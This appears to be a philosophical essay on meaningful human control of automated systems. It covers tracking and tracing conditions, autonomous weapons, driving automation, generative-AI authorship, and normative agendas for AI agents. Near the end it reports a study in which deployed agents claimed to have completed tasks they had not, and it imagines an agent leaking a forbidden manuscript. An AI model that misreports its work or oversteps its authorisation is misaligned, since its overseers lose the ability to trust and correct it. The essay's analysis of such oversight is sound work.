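The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced tracking in 1981 to explain why a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you go to make coffee when Federer is about to win. While you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him serve for the match and turn off the television. Play later resumes, and Federer wins. You believed correctly, and on good evidence, that he was the champion, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost.

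Nozick therefore added two conditions. When a person uses some method to find out whether *p* is true:

- If *p* were false, she would not believe *p* (in symbols, ¬*p* □→ ¬B*p*).
- If *p* were true, she would believe *p* (*p* □→ B*p*).

The symbol □→ stands for a subjunctive conditional, a claim about what would happen in some situation. The plain arrow of logic is too weak here because "*p* → *q*" is true whenever *p* is false, so it cannot express what would happen in situations that did not arise. A working thermometer meets both conditions, since its reading would be different if the room were warmer or colder.

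In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, a soldier relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if it would report children when they were present and not when they were absent. But a machine that acts must also follow what people want to do about the facts. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the soldier might have reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly. Without both kinds of tracking, the system resembles a person acting from a phobia, because a human mind still causes what happens but has no rational control over it.

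A machine can give right answers without tracking the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an example from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a program learns to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs and classifies new photographs correctly. But most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and the huskies were not. The program has learned to detect snow, so it will classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

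Nozick's conditionals alone might not expose this fault. If people rarely photograph huskies in snow, then had the animal in a particular picture not been a wolf, it would probably have been a husky on grass, and the program would have classified it correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by requiring correct answers in "a great variety of possible worlds", including ones with snow and ones with green vegetation. To apply this requirement, engineers need to find cases that separate the property they care about from whatever usually accompanies it.

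The console has the same fault if its software labels tracks hostile because they come from a certain radar station. Even if the machine's past results match its score of 92 per cent, they cover only the traffic that has passed the station so far. If a storm diverted an airliner past the station, the software would label it hostile, just as the classifier labelled the husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for machines that work with probabilities, and they say the required reliability depends on the machine's purpose. A hospital robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

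### The brake pedal and the journey home

A car that slows when the driver presses the brake is responding to one of her reasons, but she has others. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) order these reasons by how close they are to the car's actions. They start from traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of driving into operational control (steering and braking), tactical manoeuvring and strategic planning. They worry that this scheme sets too low a standard, because a driver could count as in control when the car follows her general plan, even if she has no idea how it does so. The scheme also classes a computer as a controller in the same sense as a person, although only a person can be responsible.

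They replace Michon's levels with a continuous scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake, are at one end and are simple and close to the act. Distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more complex and take effect through proximal ones. Norms and values, which may belong to a government or a whole society, are further away still. The scale measures only relative distance. A vehicle on Mars may take about 14 minutes to respond to a driver on Earth, but her intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than her plan for the journey.

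In 2016, a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the man at the wheel. He was supposed to supervise the car, but he had not touched the controls for a long time despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if the man had pressed the brake in time. But he also meant to reach his destination safely, and the car did not respond adequately to that plan. It didn't detect the lorry, and it couldn't recognise that he wasn't going to intervene. A better-designed car might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings.

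The car's failure to respond to the driver's inattention is better evidence for the scale than its failure to detect the lorry, because the car had signs that he was no longer carrying out his plan himself. Missing the lorry was a failure to track a fact, and any crash will conflict with a driver's plan to arrive safely. The failure to respond to his inattention also supports Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's conclusion that more automation can mean more human control. A car that could detect an inattentive driver and stop would do more by itself than the Tesla did, and it would serve the driver's plan better.

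They illustrate how a designer might use the scale with two rules:

1. Ignore any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Two fictional drivers show the results. Lucy, who dislikes automation, is driving home manually in thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, overriding her intention to go straight on because that intention conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same spot on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates, but the steering wheel and pedals stop working. The car pulls over, calls the emergency services and plays a message ordering John to put on his safety vest and help. The system puts the legal duty to rescue ahead of both his intention and his plan.

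Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on these priorities, and say other rules could give drivers more freedom. They are right to leave this open, because a reason's distance is a poor measure of its importance, so somebody has to decide which distal reasons should take priority. If a driver planned to catch a train, and braking for a cat would make her late, then under the first rule the car would not brake.

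One could also object that no machine understands reasons well enough to detect conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system includes people and surroundings as well as software. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. The car then doesn't need to understand why cyclists matter, because the people who built the road have already acted on that reason. A no-fire zone around an airport would do the same for the console, but such arrangements respond only to reasons somebody foresaw.

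### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat intentions, plans and goals as reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the word "reason" covers two things. A motivating reason is the reason a person acts on, which Davidson took to be a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can make such mistakes at any point on the scale, whether about the next turning or about the career they commute for.

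Veluwenkamp thinks tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on do. A person with a severe addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes she is about to get it, but she is unable to act on her good reasons to stop. A machine that followed her motives exactly would also be unable to act on those good reasons.

Veluwenkamp's reading conflicts with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If only normative reasons count, the weapon seems to fail the condition, because the strong reasons against the attack do not affect what it does. Veluwenkamp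 can still hold the commander responsible, because the attack traces back to someone who understood the weapon.

Motivating reasons matter more for authorship than normative reasons do. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and perhaps it should, but staying at home would then not be the gambler's own act. If the car obeys, the trip is his own act because he goes for his own reasons.

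Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking normative reasons may not show who is responsible. His argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

He concludes that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they make no essential reference to the person who has them. If you should visit your mother because the visit would produce happiness, you have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. If you should visit her because she is your mother, the reason is agent-relative.

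Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the operator, her commander and the engineers all have the same reason to spare an airliner, and a console that tracks this reason for one of them tracks it for all of them. Veluwenkamp makes a similar point about a system that always minimises casualties. Its aim is admirable, but when it kills someone unjustly, that aim does not help identify who should answer for the death.

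Defenders of the account could reject utilitarianism and similar theories, but that is a large commitment for the sake of a design standard. They could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the account would then lose the support of existing theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to retain tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves and to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

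Baum and colleagues agree that tracking concerns normative reasons but think it can still help to identify a responsible person. Their example is an AI agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. She has reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to an institution that requires it, and to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Even if the case for confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it applies to her through her role, which makes the reason hers. Baum and colleagues concede that this reply limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

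The reply works well when one person delegates to one agent. But at the console, the operator, the commander and the engineers all have roles that require them to protect civilian aircraft. If the console responds to that requirement, we cannot tell from their roles alone whose reason it is tracking. A role also gives a person reasons before she has done anything. A new operator takes on her duties when she signs in for her first shift. If the console fires a minute later, it may be tracking reasons that her role gives her, even though she has contributed nothing. Veluwenkamp's preferred option avoids both problems, but it makes tracking irrelevant to who is responsible.

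### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons a system should track, those reasons might not settle what it should do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and for most people in this position it wouldn't.

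Kozlovski argues that earlier writers on tracking overlooked such cases. Veluwenkamp's restriction to normative reasons does not help, because good normative reasons support both careers. Siebert and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers set moral limits on what a system considers. Designers could instruct a car to drive on lawns only in an emergency and never to judge its passenger's choice of destination. These limits would settle the casino case, but the reasons they allow can still fail to single out one option.

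Kozlovski also criticises the scale from proximal to distal reasons, interpreting it as giving each reason a numerical value when no unit exists for measuring reasons. The example is an officer whose soldiers have mutinied, perhaps over unpaid wages, and who must balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Some past mutinies ended in negotiation and others in executions, and Kozlovski thinks it absurd to suppose that a computer could calculate the best response.

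Kozlovski's objection is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of the reasons matters. We can order reasons by distance without a common unit. But the order resolves conflicts only between reasons at different distances, and the officer's competing values are all at the far end of the scale. The objection therefore holds in the cases where a commander would most want help.

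It also affects the person who receives a machine's advice. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. If it cites A's age, the doctor learns a reason to choose A but not why this outweighed the reasons to choose B. Perhaps nothing outweighed them, and the system could just as reasonably have chosen B. The doctor cannot fully justify the choice, but she has no clear reason to reject it either. Kozlovski warns that people in this position may stop contesting recommendations and lose ownership of their decisions.

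Two systems could track every relevant reason and still recommend different patients. The difference would come from chance or from a rule that a designer had added to break ties. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person who faces such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it, and people shape their own lives in this way. If Chang is right, a machine that chooses for the doctor takes over the part of the decision that was most distinctively the doctor's own, even though it has taken all of the doctor's reasons into account.

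Some theorists want AI systems to make no recommendation in these cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. A system could instead set out the case for each patient without ranking them, so that the doctor has its analysis but makes the choice herself. The console operator needs the same freedom when the law permits an attack but doesn't require it, as when Orwell saw the man holding up his trousers.

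### Whose reasons the console tracks

Imagine that the makers of the console have done their work well. We can find out whose reasons it tracks by changing one thing at a time:

| What is different | What the console does |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sends a civilian identification signal | Removes the label "hostile" |
| The commander has forbidden firing in the sector | Recommends holding fire |
| Lawmakers have banned attacks on this type of aircraft | Recommends holding fire, once engineers have updated the software |
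| The operator wants to spare aircraft in distress | Recommends firing, and shows nothing about distress |

The console tracks the relevant facts, the commander's orders and the law. This could be enough for meaningful human control if the tracing condition also holds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track relevant human reasons, but they say explicitly that it need not always track the operator's, provided that it sufficiently tracks those of other people, such as designers, programmers or legislators.

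The operator is in a similar position to the man in the Tesla. The system launches a missile only if she approves the recommendation, so as a whole it responds to her proximal reasons. But it doesn't respond to her plan to spare aircraft in distress, because the screen doesn't show which aircraft those are. She is the author of the launch, since she approves it for her own reasons, but only a few of her reasons could have changed what happened.

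If the designers reverse the default and disconnect the reject button, the console still responds to the facts, the commander and the law. By the same standard, it could still be under meaningful human control. But the missile launches whatever the operator thinks or does, so she is not the author of the launch. John is in the same position when his car pulls over. The car is following a legal duty that people created, and he is not the one stopping the car. He becomes an author again when he gets out to help.

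This result does not refute the theory, because a machine should often ignore the person using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not want an automated car to adopt its driver's private interpretation of the traffic rules, and most people would agree. But a government could meet a standard of meaningful human control while the operators of its weapons contributed nothing. The standard also does not guarantee that anyone else is the author of what the weapons do. Lawmakers have not shot down a particular aircraft just because a console follows their rules, in the same way that a parliament does not drive anyone's car by setting a speed limit.

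An operator can also keep authorship of an action when the system fails to track human reasons. If the label "hostile" in fact depends on the radar station, the system may not be under meaningful human control, but the launch is still the operator's action.

A better test of the operator's part would hold everyone else's reasons fixed and vary only hers, from her final decision back to the concerns behind it. At the original console, her decision affects the outcome, but most of those concerns do not. If the designers showed her distress signals and gave her time to read them, more of her concerns would affect the outcome. The launch would then express more of what she cares about, even if the machine made the same recommendation.

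### Pictures, music and text

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies tracking to people who make pictures, music or text with generative AI, and asks whether a work that a program largely produced still belongs, as a creation, to the person who requested it. Cao thinks the answer depends on whether that person's judgement and reasons shaped the work as it developed, not on how many steps they performed by hand. Having the first idea or choosing the final version isn't enough.

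In Cao's example, a user asks a program for a picture of a cat in boots. The program follows the instruction perfectly, but its default style may determine almost everything else about the picture. The user can generate many more versions and pick a favourite without her reasons affecting much beyond the subject.

People at the company that made the program influenced that style, and they may also have decided what it refuses to draw. The program could therefore respond reliably to human reasons while the user authored hardly anything in the picture. Cao avoids this result by starting from a different purpose, preserving a creator's authorship, which makes the creator's reasons the relevant ones. This choice is legitimate, but it comes from that purpose and not from the tracking condition.

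Personalisation can make a program appear to track a user's reasons when it only predicts her habits. Cao observes that a program may have data showing that someone used to like blue without responding to her reason for using blue in this work. It offers her what she has liked before, she accepts it, and her acceptance becomes further evidence of what she likes. Its predictions improve, but she has fewer opportunities to develop a new taste. By the test of subjunctive conditionals, such a program tracks her past choices rather than her reasons, because it would go on offering blue if her reasons changed today.

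Creative work also raises a difficulty that does not arise for someone who just wants to get home. Artists often discover what they are trying to do while doing it, so a program that stayed faithful to the first instruction could be tracking a reason the artist has since abandoned. Cao therefore proposes dynamic-reflexive tracking, which has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change as she works.
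- She can evaluate these changes and accept or reject them, though she need not put her judgement into words.
- Changes in her reasons alter the later direction of the work.
- She can reject the program's default direction and start one that it has not offered.

Suppose the user notices that the boots are too big, so the cat looks like a child in a parent's shoes. She decides the picture is about growing up and asks for an empty house behind the cat. If the program produces a bleak street and she builds on that, her new reason is shaping the picture. If every version still looks like a cheerful page from a storybook, her new reason isn't affecting the picture, and the third condition fails however many versions she generates.

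Cao also suggests questions that a creator can ask herself, modelled on those investors ask company founders. One is whether she would still want to express this idea if she were not using AI. These questions help her consider what she would do if things were different, but her answers are weaker evidence than trying a new direction and seeing whether the program follows.

An operator with eight seconds has no time to discover new reasons, and a weapon is a bad thing to experiment with. Cao's conditions fit the commander better. If he revises the rules of engagement after each exercise, and the console's recommendations change to match, then over several months his developing judgement shapes what the console does.

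Cao considers dynamic-reflexive tracking important but not sufficient for authorship. The creator must also understand the program's role well enough to answer for the key choices, and even that may not be enough. An art director who commissions a human illustrator can develop her ideas from one sketch to the next, reject the illustrator's habits and defend every choice, but the illustrator still drew the picture. If a program replaces the illustrator, there may be no other person to credit, but that doesn't automatically make the director the artist. Cao cites Formosa and colleagues (2025), who found that people attribute less authorship to a creator as she receives more help, and that this does not depend entirely on whether the helper is a human or an AI.

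People also seem to blame users of generative AI for harmful results more readily than they credit them for good ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2023. Cao thinks it puts creators at a disadvantage, which a clear standard of authorship could reduce. But some of the asymmetry may be justified, because a person can deserve blame for publishing a text she did not really write.

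## Control exercised before the machine acts

A commander who revises the rules of engagement after each exercise may be asleep when the console applies them. Suppose the designers also remove the operator, so that the console fires by itself whenever a track meets the commander's criteria. The launch is then probably the commander's action, if it is anyone's, even though he only wrote the criteria and switched the console on some hours earlier.

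### Tracing an outcome to an earlier choice

The commander would be responsible for the launch because of an earlier choice, just as the drunk driver is responsible for his crash. Tracing can also clear a person of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if someone had tampered with the driver's brakes or secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to that person instead.

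A pilot should check his collision-avoidance system before he relies on it. Van den Hoven calls this a meta-task responsibility, a duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other duties. No pilot can fulfil it alone, because he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat before every flight. If one of them was careless in a way he could not have discovered, responsibility for the collision traces back to that person. Designers also have to make the pilot's check possible. It would be unfair to blame him for not examining a program that the manufacturer kept secret.

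Tracing shows who is responsible, but that person may not have performed the harmful act. The drunk driver runs over the pedestrian himself, whereas the pilot who skipped the check on the ground only fails to prevent the collision.

The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an organisation in which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it.

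Commanders may struggle to meet the condition even with good training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

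### What the earlier self could foresee

The philosopher Manuel Vargas criticizes tracing in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). He describes Jeff, a manager who dismisses some of his staff so rudely that he humiliates them, without noticing his rudeness. As a teenager, Jeff saw that obnoxious boys were popular and deliberately trained himself to behave like them. Most people would hold him responsible for how he treats his staff. But if he no longer notices his rudeness, his responsibility seems to depend on that earlier choice, and no teenager could reasonably foresee that imitating his classmates would lead him to humiliate these employees decades later. Vargas thinks such cases are common, so tracing explains less than its supporters assume.

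Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that it was enough if Jeff could foresee that becoming obnoxious would lead him to treat somebody badly. Likewise, a commander can't foresee that his weapon will hit a particular farmer on a particular day, but he may well foresee that it will sometimes mistake a tractor for a tank.

This reply needs a limit, because people can foresee almost anything if the description is vague enough. Everyone who uses software knows that something may go wrong, but it would be odd to call every later fault foreseeable for that reason. A reasonable limit is that the description must be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. If the commander knows that the weapon may mistake tractors for tanks, he has a reason to keep it away from farmland. He wouldn't know what to change if he knew only that something may go wrong.

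### The responsibility-gap argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there is no suitable earlier choice to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour well enough and has enough control over it.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, and so come to follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have predicted.
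3. So neither the makers nor the users of such a machine are responsible for what it does under those rules.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame or punishment.
5. So when such a machine causes harm in this way, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either use learning machines and accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do, or preserve responsibility by doing without them.

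Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice casts doubt on the third step of the argument. Someone who releases a tiger in a park cannot predict whom it will attack or control it afterwards, but she is plainly responsible for the attack because she knew that tigers attack people. A company that sells a machine knowing that it will develop unpredictable habits is in a similar position. The argument is stronger when nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm. It then shows that nobody is to blame, but people also accept this about some accidents that involve no machine, such as a healthy tree falling on a car in a freak wind.

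In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) use this point to deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if nobody was at fault for a harm, no blame is missing, and if somebody was, the blame belongs indirectly to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine can expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines this gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate.

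This diagnosis is more useful to an engineer than Matthias's, because a machine can have a control gap before it has hurt anyone. The engineer might close the gap by improving human control, but *Artificial agents* also lists safety engineering, social control and machines that are themselves moral agents as remedies. So closing a control gap need not give anyone authorship. An automatic lift carries people at an acceptable level of risk, but nobody is the author of its stop at the fourth floor, except perhaps the passenger who pressed the button.

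### Limits set before launch

The closest military equivalent of the passenger's button is the decision to deploy a weapon. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must also make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders can keep enough control by following existing NATO targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can have control without being close to the attack in space or time, but doubt that current procedures would be enough for every future weapon.

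Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends control in advance for weapons with the human off the loop. Some campaigners want direct human control over every attack. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise and points out that it would also rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The people who deploy it can restrict what it does in three ways:

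- **Hardware.** A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade can't bring down a large building. A timer can deactivate it after an hour.
- **Place and time.** Commanders can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their tractors.
- **Targeting criteria.** They can require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings that it must never attack. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor so that it doesn't block every engagement.

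Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks only the policy loop needs people in it.

Wood supports this with the example of a smart thermostat. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it learns to keep his office feeling like that temperature to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. Wood thinks the thermostat was under his control all day, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning, and that he simply forgot his colleague. He concludes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are wrong to require machines to track moral reasons.

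Wood is right that a person can control a tool that has no information about her reasons, but he uses "control" very broadly. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, which is what matters most to the people below. If control means being able to bring an outcome into line with one's aims, the shooter has very little of it. The shooter is still the author of the shots and deserves blame for them, and that may be all Wood needs to show.

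Wood also distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out people's decisions, from "will-offloading" systems, which make decisions for them. A soldier extends her will if she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so. Someone who defers to an AI system's list of recommended targets may be offloading his will, even if he approves every strike. On this view, the console operator who clears 200 prompts in a shift could contribute less to any one launch than a commander does to the launch of a weapon that nobody can recall.

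That seems right about those two people, but the contrast depends on how they use the machines, not on the kind of machine. Wood accepts that good design and training can help a recommendation system support its user's judgement. But if the soldier accepts whatever grid square and targeting criteria a planning program suggests, she has offloaded her will before the weapon leaves the ground.

Wood says that when people use autonomous systems as extensions of their will, they remain authors of "all outcomes". Suppose the weapon destroys a bulldozer in D-14 and kills the driver. On Davidson's generous rule, killing him is the soldier's action, but she did not do it intentionally, even if she knew that the weapon might make this mistake.

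Wood's view is harder to accept when the situation changes after launch. A tank crew in D-14, for example, might decide to surrender and climb out with their hands raised. A gunner faces the same problem while a shell is in the air, but only for about a minute or less. A weapon that searches for an hour gives people much more time to surrender, flee or arrive. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the distance in space and time grows. He also excludes weapons that learn in the field, and assumes that the people who use them are competent and acting in good faith. These restrictions are sensible, but by excluding weapons that learn, he avoids Matthias's problem instead of solving it.

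### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" in which a commander could record such limits for periods when a machine is out of contact or people cannot usefully intervene. The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide for herself. Patients began using these documents in the 1970s to avoid unwanted treatment near the end of life.

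The commander prepares the directive through long practice in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation runs at a speed that suits human thought. It slows down a cyber-defence system, which acts too fast for anyone to follow, so that she can work through each decision, and it speeds up an underwater surveillance vessel, which may do almost nothing for weeks. The directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the missions and conditions it may operate in, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It also requires the machine to keep records that people can examine afterwards.

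Devitt also draws on medicine for the standards a valid directive must meet. A patient's signed consent means little if her doctors misled her or barely discussed the options. Similarly, a commander who received only the facts that suited someone else's plan has not made the decision freely enough to be responsible for what follows. Devitt wants directives to cover inaction too. If an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded boat full of civilians, for example, somebody should have decided beforehand whether it will reveal its position to help them.

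Devitt acknowledges that advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but plenty of evidence shows that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and even long conversations seldom cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't revise or depart from the directive.

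A machine's strict adherence to its directive may be a disadvantage, because the machine will follow the directive even in situations it does not fit. When a patient's directive does not fit her situation, a relative or doctor can ask what she would have wanted. Many medical directives are refusals, which are easier to write in advance than permissions. "No tube feeding" is clear whatever illness the patient develops, but permission to attack requires a description of every situation in which attacking would be wrong. A directive is therefore more reliable for recording what a weapon must not do than what it may do. Devitt argues only that an autonomous weapon whose use is justified should have a directive, and does not endorse any particular weapon.

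### Why nobody can check every act

People have to plan ahead with weapons mainly because weapons act fast, and with office software because it handles so many items. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research-group leader's AI agent, which also arranges her meetings, runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 960 a day. If she spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take eight hours, leaving her little reason to delegate her messages to the agent. An organisation with a thousand such agents would need a thousand people checking their work full time.

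Software companies already face this problem. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site relates this to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

Checking only the finished work is quicker, but each check then covers many more decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Someone who approves two days' work at once may not know which choices she would have made differently.

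### A normative agenda for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues therefore want the group leader to write a "normative agenda", a document that states the conditions under which the agent may act for her. It has four kinds of content, though they overlap:

- **Purposes** state what the agent should achieve and which goals take priority. She might tell it to answer routine messages and protect her time for research.
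- **Authorisation boundaries** state what it may do and use. It might be free to decline unsolicited requests from journalists but forbidden to send out unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations** are values and commitments for the agent to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to supervise her students.
- **Escalation triggers** tell it when to stop and ask her, for example if a request is unlike any it has seen.

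The considerations are her distal reasons, written down. Without them, the agenda would be just a list of rules, and it would fail whenever a new fact changed what a rule should imply. For example, if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator who now also writes for a newspaper, the usual reason for declining no longer applies.

Even a careful agenda can go wrong in a way that no single action reveals. Suppose 12 collaborators and journalists ask weeks ahead to see the group leader in a particular week, and 12 students ask for the same week, mostly a day ahead. The agent fills her calendar in the order the requests arrived, accepting 11 of the outsiders and refusing 9 of the students. Each refusal has a good explanation, since the slot was already taken, but together they amount to neglecting her students, which she would never have approved. Baum and colleagues describe the same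 problem with a confidential, unpublished manuscript. The agent sends it to one colleague after another, each time for a good reason, until half a dozen people have it.

She has to compare the whole week with what she cares about. Reviewing the refusals one at a time would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with any of them individually. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle of specifying, running and inspecting, in which each inspection leads to a better agenda. Here she might reserve four hours a week for students, or add an alert for when the agent is about to refuse the same student a second time.

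She also learns something about herself from inspection. She may not have written down her commitment to her students because it seemed too obvious to mention, or because she had never had to weigh it against an interview. Some weeks she will find that the agenda didn't rank two considerations, and she may not know which matters more. Others who are affected can also object. A student may point out that the reserved hours clash with the laboratory course.

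For this to work, the software must let her express reasons with exceptions, not only fixed rules, keep records that she can read in the time she has, and put her revisions into effect before the next round of decisions. An agenda that the agent cannot follow only records what she wanted. Baum and colleagues say that the evidence on deployed agents is sobering, and that organisations should postpone using high-risk systems that cannot meet these requirements.

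### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the group leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work every week, but a confidential draft still leaked through an exchange unlike any before it. Baum and colleagues hold that she is answerable for the leak. They use an idea that their co-author Maximilian Kiener calls strict moral answerability.

A person is answerable when others can fairly demand reasons from her. This does not imply blame. She may justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or offer an excuse by admitting a fault that she could not reasonably have avoided. She may also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. The people entitled to ask are those whose interests the agenda was meant to protect, such as the student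 or the colleague whose draft leaked. They keep this right even if the records are too poor for her to work out why the agent acted as it did.

"Strict" means what it does in law, where some offences require neither intention nor negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and nobody can respond to a danger she could not foresee. Kiener replies that there are two such opportunities. One is the chance to notice the danger at the time, which the group leader didn't have. The other is the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, which she had every time she wrote or revised the agenda.

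Kiener's reply faces the same difficulty as the reply to Vargas, because it depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. "Confidential papers reach the wrong people" is narrow enough for her to take precautions against it. The reply is weaker for harms unlike any she had reason to consider. It also only partly answers Matthias, who could agree that she owes an explanation and still say that nobody is to blame for the leak. Baum and colleagues accept this and leave open who should pay compensation.

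Being answerable for the leak does not make her its author either. For example, a head teacher may have to explain to parents how a pupil got lost on a school trip that she organised well but did not attend.

### Four ways an agenda can fail

When somebody is at fault, Baum and colleagues use the stage at which the process failed to identify who it was. The table applies their four failures to the secretary agent:

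| Failure | What might happen | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentions students | The group leader |
| Translation | The software turns "make time for students" into a rule to accept every student's request | The provider of the software |
| Compliance | The agent sends out a manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the week's work with the agenda | The group leader if she skipped the review, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

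More than one person may have to answer for the same harm, and Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If a leak involves both the group leader's role and a defect in the software, she and the provider are each fully answerable. Baum and colleagues therefore expect to find too many responsible people more often than too few, and they think it is easier to decide whom to question first than to find someone to hold responsible when nobody is.

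The categories are clearly defined but may be hard to apply. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported completing tasks that they had not completed. If the secretary agent falsely reports that it offered every student another appointment, the group leader could inspect the record carefully and still not discover this compliance failure until a student complained.

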